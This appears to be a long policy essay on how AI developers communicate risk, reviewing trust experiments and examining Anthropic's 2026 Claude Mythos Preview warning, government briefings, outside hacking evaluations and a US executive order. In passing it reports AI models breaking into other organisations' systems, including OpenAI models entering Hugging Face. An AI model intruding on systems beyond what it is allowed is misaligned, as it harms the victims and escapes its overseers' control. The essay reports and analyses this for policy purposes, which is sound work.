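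The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and in its source by 0.12. Kerr and colleagues then asked 2,309 people in Britain about COVID deaths, either in the past week or in the week ahead. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Even a range that wide did not significantly lower trust in the number or its source. The sentence again lowered trust in the number, but not in its source.

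Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in either study. This seems to conflict with Petersen and colleagues' finding that openness increases trust, but they compared candour with vague reassurance, while Kerr and colleagues compared it with a precise figure. A candid message earns clearly more trust than a vague one, but only about as much as a confident number, at least until the number turns out to be wrong.

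Anthropic expressed most of its August risk assessment in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely". Kerr and colleagues did not test such words, which they distinguish from simply saying that uncertainty exists. But van der Bles and colleagues cite a large body of research showing that people differ considerably in what they take "likely" to mean. One minister could read "somewhat likely" as just over 50% and another as 80%.

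Developers can give numbers for what they have counted, such as how often their monitors caught a planted attack or what share of code changes engineers reviewed, but they should not put a range on everything. Statisticians can calculate a margin of error for unemployment because they know how they drew the sample. Nobody has a comparable method for the chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and an invented range would dishonestly imply precision. Developers have to describe what they haven't counted in words, and they should define those words.

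In a review of earlier research, Stedtnitz and colleagues report that people react worst to uncertainty when it comes from disagreement among experts, and mind it much less when it comes from limited data or chance. This is a problem for AI, where experts disagree publicly about how large the risks are. An official who hears first from a developer and later from a critic may end up trusting neither. If both can say beforehand which facts they agree on, the official can at least rely on those.

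### When the first figure proves wrong

A confident statement has its greatest advantage when someone first makes it. Two studies followed people a little longer, until worse news arrived.

Stedtnitz and colleagues ran their experiment on 22 December 2020 with 2,165 people in the UK. Participants imagined being offered a COVID vaccine and read the manufacturer's estimate of either its safety or its effectiveness. Some saw a single figure, some saw a range as well, and some also read why an exact estimate was impossible. Later in the same survey, after answering questions about themselves, they read an update from the vaccine's first months of use. The new figure was at the worst end of the range. For example, the manufacturer first estimated that 2 people in 10,000 would have serious side effects, and the update raised this to 6.

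The range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine at the start. The only drawback was that people who read the safety range with an explanation thought the vaccine slightly less safe, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. This could be because the explanation mentioned that side effects might emerge later.

After the update, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were more willing to have the vaccine than people who had seen only a single figure. The difference for safety was in the same direction but not quite statistically significant. The range worked by changing people's expectations. Those who had seen it were more likely to say that the new figure was what they had expected, and less likely to say that the vaccine was a little less safe or effective than they had expected.

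The benefit was limited, and the range did little to protect people's opinions of the vaccine's safety or effectiveness. Stedtnitz and colleagues did not measure trust in the manufacturer. Their participants were also unusually keen on vaccines and only reported what they would do.

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) measured trust in the speaker in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. In November 2020 they asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. In one version, he confirmed that it was 60 per cent effective, would significantly reduce infections and would allow the government to lift restrictions. In the other, he said it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, explained that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and said only that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. All participants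 then read that, according to the best research, the vaccine was closer to 40 per cent effective.

Both groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement, so he gained nothing by sounding certain. After the conflicting research, trust fell in both groups, but further among people who had heard the confident version (d = 0.34). Their willingness to have the vaccine also fell further, by a similar margin.

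The final figure of 40 per cent was well outside the cautious speaker's range of 50 to 70, so he was wrong too, but people still forgave him more readily. That is encouraging for developers, because their ranges will often be wrong. But the cautious announcement differed from the other in more than its range. It also included an explanation, an admission that the government might not know everything, and more modest promises. Batteux and colleagues can't tell which of these differences made people more forgiving, and a range on its own might have had less effect.

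A failed forecast can also reduce trust without reducing acceptance. Batteux and colleagues cite an investment study in which people lost trust in forecasters who had admitted no uncertainty and turned out to be wrong, but did not withdraw their money. Similarly, a government may keep using a developer's models after a failed promise even though it trusts the developer less.

Developers often have to correct early accounts of an incident, as Anthropic did with the date of Claude's first break-in. A company can say in its first account how many of its records it has searched and how likely it is to find more cases. Batteux's results suggest that officials would then respond better to a correction, though people in the experiment waited minutes for it and officials may wait months.

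### Doubt out of proportion to the evidence

Admitting uncertainty can also mislead when scientists have largely settled a question. In May the University of Copenhagen (2026) described a study in which researchers showed 2,989 American adults a health authority's statements about vaccines, which either reflected the scientific consensus or emphasised doubt. People who read the doubtful statement trusted the health authority less and were more likely to accept conspiracy theories or a selective use of research.

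They also became less willing to get vaccinated themselves. Nautilus reports that the effects did not depend on political affiliation. Robert Böhm, who led the study, told LISAvienna that anyone who communicates uncertainty should also explain the overall state of the research and clearly recommend what to do.

This result is consistent with the earlier ones, because the ranges in the experiments by van der Bles and Kerr reflected real limits in the data, whereas the doubtful statement exaggerated them. Candour requires expressing the right amount of uncertainty, and a developer can express too little or too much. It might declare a model safe when its tests cannot show that. It might also describe the cause of an incident as unclear when it can identify the cause from its own logs, which would seem modest and spare it some embarrassment.

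Böhm's advice about context is harder to follow in AI than in medicine, because there is no consensus to report on many of the largest risks. A developer can still separate what its tests established from what it infers, and say which outsiders have seen the evidence. Without that context, an official who hears that "we cannot rule out" some danger has no way to tell whether the developer thinks it likely.

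### Trust in AI companies

In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) studied what makes people trust a company that develops AI. In February 2024 they recruited 702 people in Singapore through Telegram groups, and 600 completed the experiment, each grading 40 short descriptions of imaginary companies. The researchers treated the first 13 as practice and analysed the other 27, a total of 16,200 grades.

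The descriptions differed in five features: how much the company explained its technology, whether it considered society and listened to customers, whose standards it followed, what data it used, and how well its technology handled complex situations. Each feature had three levels, so there were 243 possible companies. Because the features varied independently, Prissé and colleagues could estimate how much each one added to the grade.

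| Feature of the company | Compared with | Added to the average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Explains fully how its AI works | No explanations | 1.82 |
| Explains selectively | No explanations | 0.87 |
| Sees its technology's benefits for society and acts on customers' feedback | Does neither | 1.52 |
| Follows international standards | Its own internal standards | 0.62 |
| Follows national standards | Its own internal standards | 0.47 |
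| Trains on a large amount of public data | A small amount of public data | 0.43 |
| Technology copes with a variety of complex environments | Copes only with standard ones | 0.14 |

A company with the worst description on every feature would get a grade of about 2.9, and full explanations alone would raise that to about 4.7. Explaining the technology counted for roughly thirteen times as much as making it work in a wide range of situations, perhaps because people assumed that any product on sale would work well enough for them. Full explanations helped even more when the company also listened to its customers.

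The participants never saw an explanation. They read only that "the company provides full explanations", and they responded favourably without learning whether the explanations were true or whether anyone could follow them. The result is therefore weaker encouragement for developers to be open than it first appears. Prissé and colleagues conclude that explaining the technology in public seems to inspire confidence even if people may not understand it.

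In O'Neill's terms, that is trust without evidence of trustworthiness. A dishonest company could gain the same 1.8 points by announcing that it was transparent. The finding about standards is more useful, because people gave more credit to outside rules than to the company's own code of conduct. Whether the outside rules were national or international made little difference.

The descriptions contained no bad news either, since the company explained how its technology worked but not how it had failed. Participants in Singapore weren't asked to rate a developer that had admitted, for example, that its model broke into another company's systems. Prissé's study therefore supports the claim that people like openness in an AI company, but it can't show whether they would still like it after the company disclosed a failure.

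### Admitting to using AI

Other research seems to point the opposite way. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, report 13 experiments in which people who admitted using AI in their work were trusted less than people who said nothing. A student, for instance, may trust a professor less if the professor says that AI helped to grade an essay. Trust fell further when someone else exposed a person's use of AI.

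Admitting the use of AI differs from disclosing its risks, so this does not give developers a clear reason to keep quiet. The professor's admission is about her own conduct and suggests that she did less of the work than the student expected. The student can do little with it except think less of her. A developer that warns a bank about a model's hacking ability gives the bank information it can act on, and the warning need not imply that the developer did anything wrong.

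An incident notice falls between the two. When OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it both warned others about what such models could do and admitted its own failure. Schilke and Reimann's finding about exposure is most relevant here. Silence protects trust only if nobody finds out, and a developer whose model has entered someone else's computers cannot count on secrecy, because the victim may announce it first, as Hugging Face did.

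In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) looked at how much detail people want in a disclosure. They recruited 40 people around a research institute to read short news articles that AI had helped to write, and analysed the answers of 34. Everyone first read articles with no disclosure. In the next two sessions, 16 saw a single line saying AI had edited or largely generated the article. The other 18 saw a paragraph that also described the steps AI had carried out, said that human editors had checked the result, and gave an address for reporting errors.

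The single line did no measurable harm. Readers rated their trust in the outlet at 10.3 out of 15 with it and 9.9 without any disclosure. The detailed paragraph also left trust in the outlet at 9.9, but it lowered trust in individual lifestyle articles from 9.9 to 9.2. Trust in political articles barely changed. At the end of each session, half of the readers who had seen no disclosure said they would subscribe to the outlet, compared with 4 of the 18 who had read the detailed paragraph on largely AI-written articles.

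Yet when Prajod and colleagues showed the 34 readers both the one-line and the detailed disclosure, 22 preferred the detailed one. They liked knowing which steps AI had done and having somewhere to report mistakes. Of the 11 who preferred the one-line version, 8 suggested a short notice that readers could open for more. Twenty-four readers wanted governments to regulate such disclosures, though some doubted that anyone could enforce the rules.

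So people asked for the version that made them trust the articles less. This is not irrational, since a patient may also want to know the risks of an operation even though hearing them will make her less keen to have it. Prajod and colleagues treat the result as a trade-off between trust and transparency, but lower trust is a loss only if the articles deserved more trust than readers gave them after the disclosure.

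The readers' behaviour supports this more generous view. They could spend a token to see an article's original source, and believed that their tokens were limited. They did so for 31 per cent of articles with no disclosure, 42 per cent of those with the one-line disclosure and 46 per cent of those with the paragraph-long disclosure. People learn what deserves their trust by checking sources, so a disclosure that prompts them to check is useful. In interviews, however, more readers cited curiosity about the topic as a reason for checking than cited trust.

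All these figures come from a very small study. If two more of the 18 readers had decided to subscribe, the most striking result would have been much weaker. Because everyone read the undisclosed articles first, boredom or practice could explain some of the change between sessions. Prajod and colleagues also excluded six people who had not noticed or read a disclosure. This helps to show the effect of a disclosure on people who read it, but many real readers would skip it.

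A short notice with more detail underneath, as suggested, would suit a system card. A minister could read one page with the main findings, the largest doubts and the name of whoever checked them, and her advisers could read the rest. The page would have to include the unfavourable facts too. If the developer used it for reassurance and left the problems to the detailed sections, most readers would get something close to the vague message that failed in Petersen's study.

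### Ministers, directors and repeated briefings

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, students and staff at a research institute. None were ministers, legislators or company directors. They read a message once, alone, and had no power over the people who sent it. A company director hears from the same chief executive for years and can question or dismiss him. She may forgive a single wrong forecast more easily than a newspaper reader would, because she knows his record, or less easily, because she acted on the forecast.

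Experiments on people in power are difficult partly because so few people hold power. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Batteux and colleagues found, a researcher would need about 136 people in each of two groups. The OpenAI board that dismissed Altman had six members. To detect an effect as small as the one ranges had on trust in a figure, the researcher would need about 700 people in each group, so each group would be larger than the US Congress.

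These experiments also don't show whether a tenth candid warning works as well as the first. Stedtnitz and Batteux each gave people one announcement and one update in a single sitting, whereas developers and officials now meet repeatedly as new models appear. Nor do the experiments show how trust recovers after a company has deceived people, as opposed to making an honest mistake.

Most of the researchers also measured what people said rather than what they did. Prajod's readers spent tokens, but the outlet they subscribed to did not exist. For AI policy, the important behaviour would be whether an official asked to see the evidence, paid for better defences or delayed a purchase. An official could do all three because she distrusted the developer or because she trusted its warning, so a researcher would also have to ask her about trust.

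Governments could fill some of these gaps using the emergency exercises that civil servants already take part in. An organiser could give half the participants a confident briefing on an imaginary AI model and the other half a candid one with the same central estimate, then send everyone worse news a month later. The organiser could record which questions participants asked and what they spent from an exercise budget, and ask them how much they trusted the company before and after the worse news. With several hundred officials across departments, the exercise would be large enough to detect an effect like Batteux's.

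## Claude Mythos Preview: warning officials, banks and the public in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available because hackers could misuse it. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted people to fix their software first. To persuade them, it had to be frank about an alarming capability, which risked making some people overreact and prompting others to look for the flaws.

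### The order of telling

Some US officials heard about Claude Mythos Preview before the public did. An unnamed Anthropic official, cited in Bloomberg's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI* (published in the Miami Herald), said the company had briefed senior people across the government on everything the model could do, in attack and defence. Those briefed included staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks such as those of banks and power plants, and of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. Nobody has published the dates or contents of these briefings, so the only account of how candid they were comes from Anthropic.

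On a call about a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of leading AI and security companies about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Dario Amodei took part for Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026).

Anthropic gave companies that maintain important software access to the model itself. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 more organisations. Many partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use so that these organisations could search their own code and fix what they found before attackers had a comparable tool.

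The public got the announcement, a system card and technical details of some flaws that developers had already repaired. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document about the flaw. The hash committed Anthropic to specific claims without revealing the flaw to attackers. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. A hash does not prove that the flaw is real, however, so readers in April had to take that on trust. Most citizens could do little except install updates promptly.

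On the same day, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks at the Treasury. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* says the meeting was meant to ensure that the banks knew about the risks and were defending their systems. Bloomberg adds that they urged the banks to run Mythos on their own software. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, though TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* listed Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley as having access a month later. Banks without access could not follow the advice to run Mythos, though they could still tighten their defences.

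Congress was briefed later. Staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, who could advise members and prepare hearings, attended classified sessions that were among the first briefings lawmakers had from AI companies on the threat, according to A News. The sessions also covered a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. Anthropic's executives spoke to committee members in mid-May.

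The officials who run the government's computers also had to wait for a briefing. Anthropic briefed the agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, a month after the public announcement, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). In mid-April the White House had emailed technology chiefs at the Cabinet departments to say that it was preparing safeguards that might let them use Mythos, and to expect more information in the coming weeks. Their systems were an obvious target for foreign hackers, and a briefing in March would have let them start work alongside Microsoft and Apple.

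### A warning without the model

The Federal Reserve helped to raise the alarm, and Powell, then its chair, urged banks to use the model, but the Fed could not use it. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, found that the central bank lacked access for at least three months. On 15 July, 99 days after the meeting with the banks, Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that he was still asking for it. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. The Fed could still have searched for flaws with weaker models, since Anthropic said that those on public sale could find large numbers of them.

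CISA was in a similar position. Anthropic had briefed the agency, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA had no access to the model, while the National Security Agency did. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the agency got the model only in June and that the White House had still not set clear rules for its use. According to a Reuters report cited in Paganini's *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (2026), CISA was running Mythos on federal code in July.

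It is unclear who was responsible for the delay. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce under the Trump administration, which may have slowed it. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic. The company had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had then declared it a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that several people would not discuss the model because of the litigation. Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, told Axios that engagement for its own sake is usually a huge waste of time, and that an agency needs people who can turn meetings into policy.

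CISA had the information early but lacked the tool and perhaps the staff to use it. A better plan would have set a date for each agency to get access, or had it start with a weaker model. British officials were better placed in one respect, because their own AI Security Institute had tested Mythos. The governor of the Bank of England named the model as a risk on 15 April, and the Bank's resilience group was arranging an emergency briefing for the heads of the eight largest British banks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*.

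### The charge of marketing

A company's warning that its product is dangerously powerful can also serve as advertising. The Project Glasswing announcement reported that Mythos scored higher than any other model on a range of coding tests, and gave the price partners would pay once their free use ran out.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the model was incrementally better than its recent predecessors. He thought it showed the need for better regulation but was not the immediate threat that the media and the public had been led to expect. In June, he pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the warning, and he summed up the company's method as "scare, hype, release".

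He traced this method to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly fluent text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misinformation. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then the smaller versions had not caused the harms it feared, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *Is Anthropic's "Too Dangerous to Release" Claim Just Brilliant AI Safety Marketing Strategy?* Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the risk to get attention. Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 post.

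Anthropic's warning resembled OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 but was easier to check. OpenAI was predicting what people would do with fluent text, which nobody could verify in advance. Anthropic's claims were mainly about flaws in existing software, and the software's developers could confirm or reject them. OpenAI's eventual release of the full GPT-2 model doesn't prove that it had exaggerated the danger. It released small versions first to watch for misuse, and after seeing little, it would have released the full model whether or not its original fear was sincere.

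Marcus has a stronger case about the timing of Anthropic's next release. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for general access to a model like Mythos. By the middle of the month, Anthropic had made Fable 5, a version of Mythos with guardrails, more broadly available. This was consistent with its statement in April that it wanted to release such models eventually, once it had better safeguards, but outsiders had reason to ask what had improved so quickly.

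David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the White House's AI adviser, was inclined to disbelieve Anthropic. He said on his podcast that whenever the company scares people, one has to ask whether it is "part of their Chicken Little routine". An Associated Press story in Newsmax also quotes him saying that in this case he would give Anthropic credit and call the threat "more on the real side". He explained that as coding models improve, they will naturally get better at finding bugs and combining them into attacks. Sacks still distrusted Anthropic, but he accepted the claim because he could follow the argument without relying on the company's word.

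### What outsiders found

Anthropic's commercial motive is a reason to check its warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most useful early check, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

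The harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

These results support Anthropic's claim of a real advance, but AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. In AISI's May tests, a newer version completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

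Some of the dispute about hype arose because there were two versions of Mythos. The research group Epoch AI points out that some tests used an early version that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use. People who saw those results reasonably concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, but its partners had the much stronger April version. Much of the argument would have been avoided if everyone who published a score had said which version they tested.

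The partners' repairs are another kind of evidence. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reported in *The zero-days are numbered* that one release included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos. An older Claude model had led to 22 such fixes. Mozilla was collaborating with Anthropic, but it had no obvious reason to invent faults in its own product. It also wrote that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. This suggests that Mythos was dangerous because it could do work requiring rare expertise quickly and at low cost, not because it had discovered a new kind of weakness.

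Daniel Stenberg, who leads work on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was less impressed. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), he stressed that the title meant a single vulnerability. Of the five findings Mythos reported in curl, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real security flaw, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

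A larger sample gives a fairer picture than the results from Firefox or curl. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* reported that Mythos had found 6,202 flaws in open-source software that it rated high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, with limited help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real but only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) were high or critical in severity.

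Patrick Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public ledger about three months later. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the two most serious categories, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. Mythos evidently overrated severity. But if only half of the 6,202 flaws were serious, there would still be about 3,100, in addition to those that partners found in their own products. Anthropic's April claim of thousands of serious vulnerabilities therefore looks sound.

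Fixing flaws took much longer than finding them. By 22 May, developers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Garrity counted 202 fixes in the ledger, out of 26,153 findings of all severities, though Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Many maintainers are volunteers, and an accurate warning was of limited use to those who already had more reports than they could handle.

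There is less evidence about the government's own systems. In June a US official told the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). If that is true, the officials who took the April warning seriously had good reason to.

### Why repeated warnings lose force

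Anthropic often warns about AI. A Financial Times analysis, carried in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that about 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. These counts don't show whether the warnings were right. To judge that, a listener needs to know how often the developer warns about models that turn out to be harmless.

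As an invented example, suppose that 10 out of 100 new models are dangerous, and that a developer warns officials about 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 30 per cent of the harmless ones. Officials would receive about 9 correct warnings and 27 false alarms. A model that prompted a warning would therefore have only a 25 per cent chance of being dangerous, even if the developer is entirely sincere.

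Now suppose an independent laboratory tests the models, and its test flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Among the 36 models with warnings, it would on average flag 7.2 of the 9 dangerous ones and 2.7 of the 27 harmless ones. A flagged model would therefore have about a 73 per cent chance of being dangerous (7.2 divided by 9.9), and a model that wasn't flagged would have about a 7 per cent chance.

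The value of a warning depends heavily on how often the developer warns about harmless models. In each row below, the developer warns about 90 per cent of dangerous models.

| Share of harmless models that also get a warning | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger if the independent test also flags the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 94% |
| 30% | 25% | 73% |
| 60% | 14% | 57% |

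Officials learn little from a developer that warns about nearly everything. The independent test helps in every row, but only if the laboratory's mistakes are unrelated to the developer's. AISI ran its own tests on Mythos, so its findings could change the mind of someone who distrusted Anthropic.

Whether a 25 per cent chance of danger is enough to act on depends on the cost of acting. If a dangerous model would cost a bank $20 million (again an invented figure), the expected loss at 25 per cent is $5 million, so it is worth spending $2 million on extra repairs that would prevent it. Shutting down some online services might prevent the same loss but cost $10 million. That would be too much at 25 per cent but reasonable at 73 per cent. Officials can therefore take cheap precautions on a developer's word and wait for an independent test before taking expensive ones.

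In practice, people estimate how often a developer is wrong by remembering warnings that were not followed by harm. This can make a successful warning look like a false alarm. Marcus's evidence in June was that "the world has not ended", but by then Anthropic's partners had spent two months finding and repairing flaws. If those repairs prevented serious attacks, the result would look the same as if there had never been a danger.

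A developer can make its record easier to judge by making predictions that outsiders can check. In April, Clark predicted that other companies would have systems like Mythos within a few months, and that freely downloadable Chinese models would match it a year to a year and a half later. OpenAI previewed a model with similar hacking abilities within weeks, according to its spokeswoman, so the first part of his forecast held up well.

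Research on storms suggests that false alarms do some harm, but not consistently. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States that had recently had more false alarms. But *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998), which studied two hurricanes that threatened the Carolinas in 1996, found little sign that an unnecessary evacuation for the first made residents ignore the second.

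How forecasters express a warning may also matter. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide whether to treat icy roads on the basis of a forecast. Giving them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than modestly reducing false alarms did. AI developers have too few past cases to calculate such probabilities, but they can report how many of their earlier warnings proved right.

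### Who panicked

Officials sometimes keep bad news quiet because they expect the public to panic. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who studied disasters from the 1950s onward, found that panicked flight was rare. It tended to happen when people believed they were about to be trapped, felt powerless to stop it and thought they were on their own. In most emergencies people behaved sensibly and helped one another.

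The news about Mythos created none of those conditions for most people, who could install an update and carry on. Marcus wrote that the world had been panicking, but his examples were a tweet from Axios and a New York Times columnist. Warnings about banks need more care than most, because customers who expect others to withdraw their money have a reason to withdraw theirs first, even from a sound bank. That was a good reason to brief the bank chiefs in private, but it would not have justified telling the public there was no danger. Vague reassurance had already failed in the vaccine experiments.

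Officials seem to have reacted most strongly in April. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that researchers had looked for panic almost entirely among the general public. They wrote that people in power can fear public panic, cause panic, and panic themselves. Panic among officials can do more harm because a frightened official can close a building or ban a product.

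The Wall Street Journal report *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes an April call on which Vance told technology executives that models like Mythos threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. A White House briefing had contributed to his concern. The report calls the administration's response chaotic and says some officials and congressional aides feared an overreaction. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the mood as something like "a mild panic", though it discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic. The change was abrupt, as Vance had warned against "hand-wringing about safety" in February 2025.

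Others in the administration thought it was moving too slowly. According to E&E News, Bessent worried that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was not acting quickly enough to protect the financial system and other critical infrastructure. The government probably overreacted in one respect and did too little in another.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that denying the danger had left the White House unprepared, but that overreaction could do even more damage. His main reason is that overreaction would probably give governments more control over models like Mythos, and governments are the one legitimate group that sometimes benefits when software stays insecure. They sometimes keep a flaw secret so that they can use it for spying or attack, whereas the companies that maintain software want to repair its flaws.

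Ball wanted the government's role to be public and limited, though he did not want companies to release such models as soon as they had trained them. He thought the White House was instead running something like a licensing system with no legal basis, on the principle of "just 'cause we said so". He discloses a link to a nonprofit that promotes the arrangement he favours, in which private bodies verify AI companies' claims. Despite this link, his point about incentives is a good one, and it applies even if Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic said.

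The administration's main restriction that spring gave Ball's warning some support. Officials asked Anthropic not to extend access to more organisations that manage critical digital infrastructure, and Platformer reports that the administration opposed a plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Officials were worried about security, and unauthorised users had already reached Mythos through an outside vendor. They also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government users as well, which the company denied.

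However, for eight weeks after the announcement, the restriction kept the model from most power, water and healthcare organisations, which could have used it to find flaws in their systems. Hospitals and water plants were among the places Vance was most worried about. Anthropic acknowledged that its first group of partners included too few organisations from these industries. On 2 June, after working with the government on the expansion, it added about 150 organisations, many of them from these industries.

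## Briefing the US government before a model's release

When Anthropic warned officials about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it largely chose for itself whom to tell and in what order. In late June, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV cited an unnamed person who said each company had made up its own process for telling the government about a powerful new model. It was unclear whom in government to brief, how much detail to share and how far ahead of the launch to do it.

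Companies had one regular point of contact, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it review models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, as Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports. But CAISI is a testing body. In April, the Treasury had handled the banks, CISA had handled the civilian networks, and the White House had decided how far access should spread, so a developer that had shown its model to CAISI could not assume that the others knew about it.

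### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June meant to replace this improvisation with a procedure. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It would apply to "covered frontier models", whose hacking ability passes a threshold. The agencies would set the threshold using classified tests, and the director of the NSA would decide which models had passed it.

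There are good reasons to classify such tests. Foreign hackers would learn from a published test which abilities worry the NSA most, and a developer could train its model to score just under the threshold. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its model is over it, so the framework had to give developers a way to ask the government while a model was still under development. Officials could share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

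If the NSA decided that a model was covered, the developer could give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would then jointly choose "trusted partners", who would get the model early so they could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and power plants.

The 30 days in the order come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, though press reports generally described them as a period before public release. If a company planned to give a model to partners on 31 March and to everyone else on 30 April, the government could have it from 1 March, two months before the public. Because the order allows "up to" 30 days, a company that offered three days would also be following it. Trump had walked away from an earlier draft in May that allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive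 order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The order leaves out much of what a government might want to know. Its threshold concerns hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. It provides for access to the model but not to its development history, such as its training data or earlier incidents. Because the 30 days depend on a planned release, access would never be due for a powerful model that a developer kept for its own use.

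Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence to release models. That assurance covered only the new framework. The government had other legal powers over AI companies, and it used one of them ten days later.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government acted under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic then shut off both models for everyone, perhaps because a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot easily check each one's nationality.

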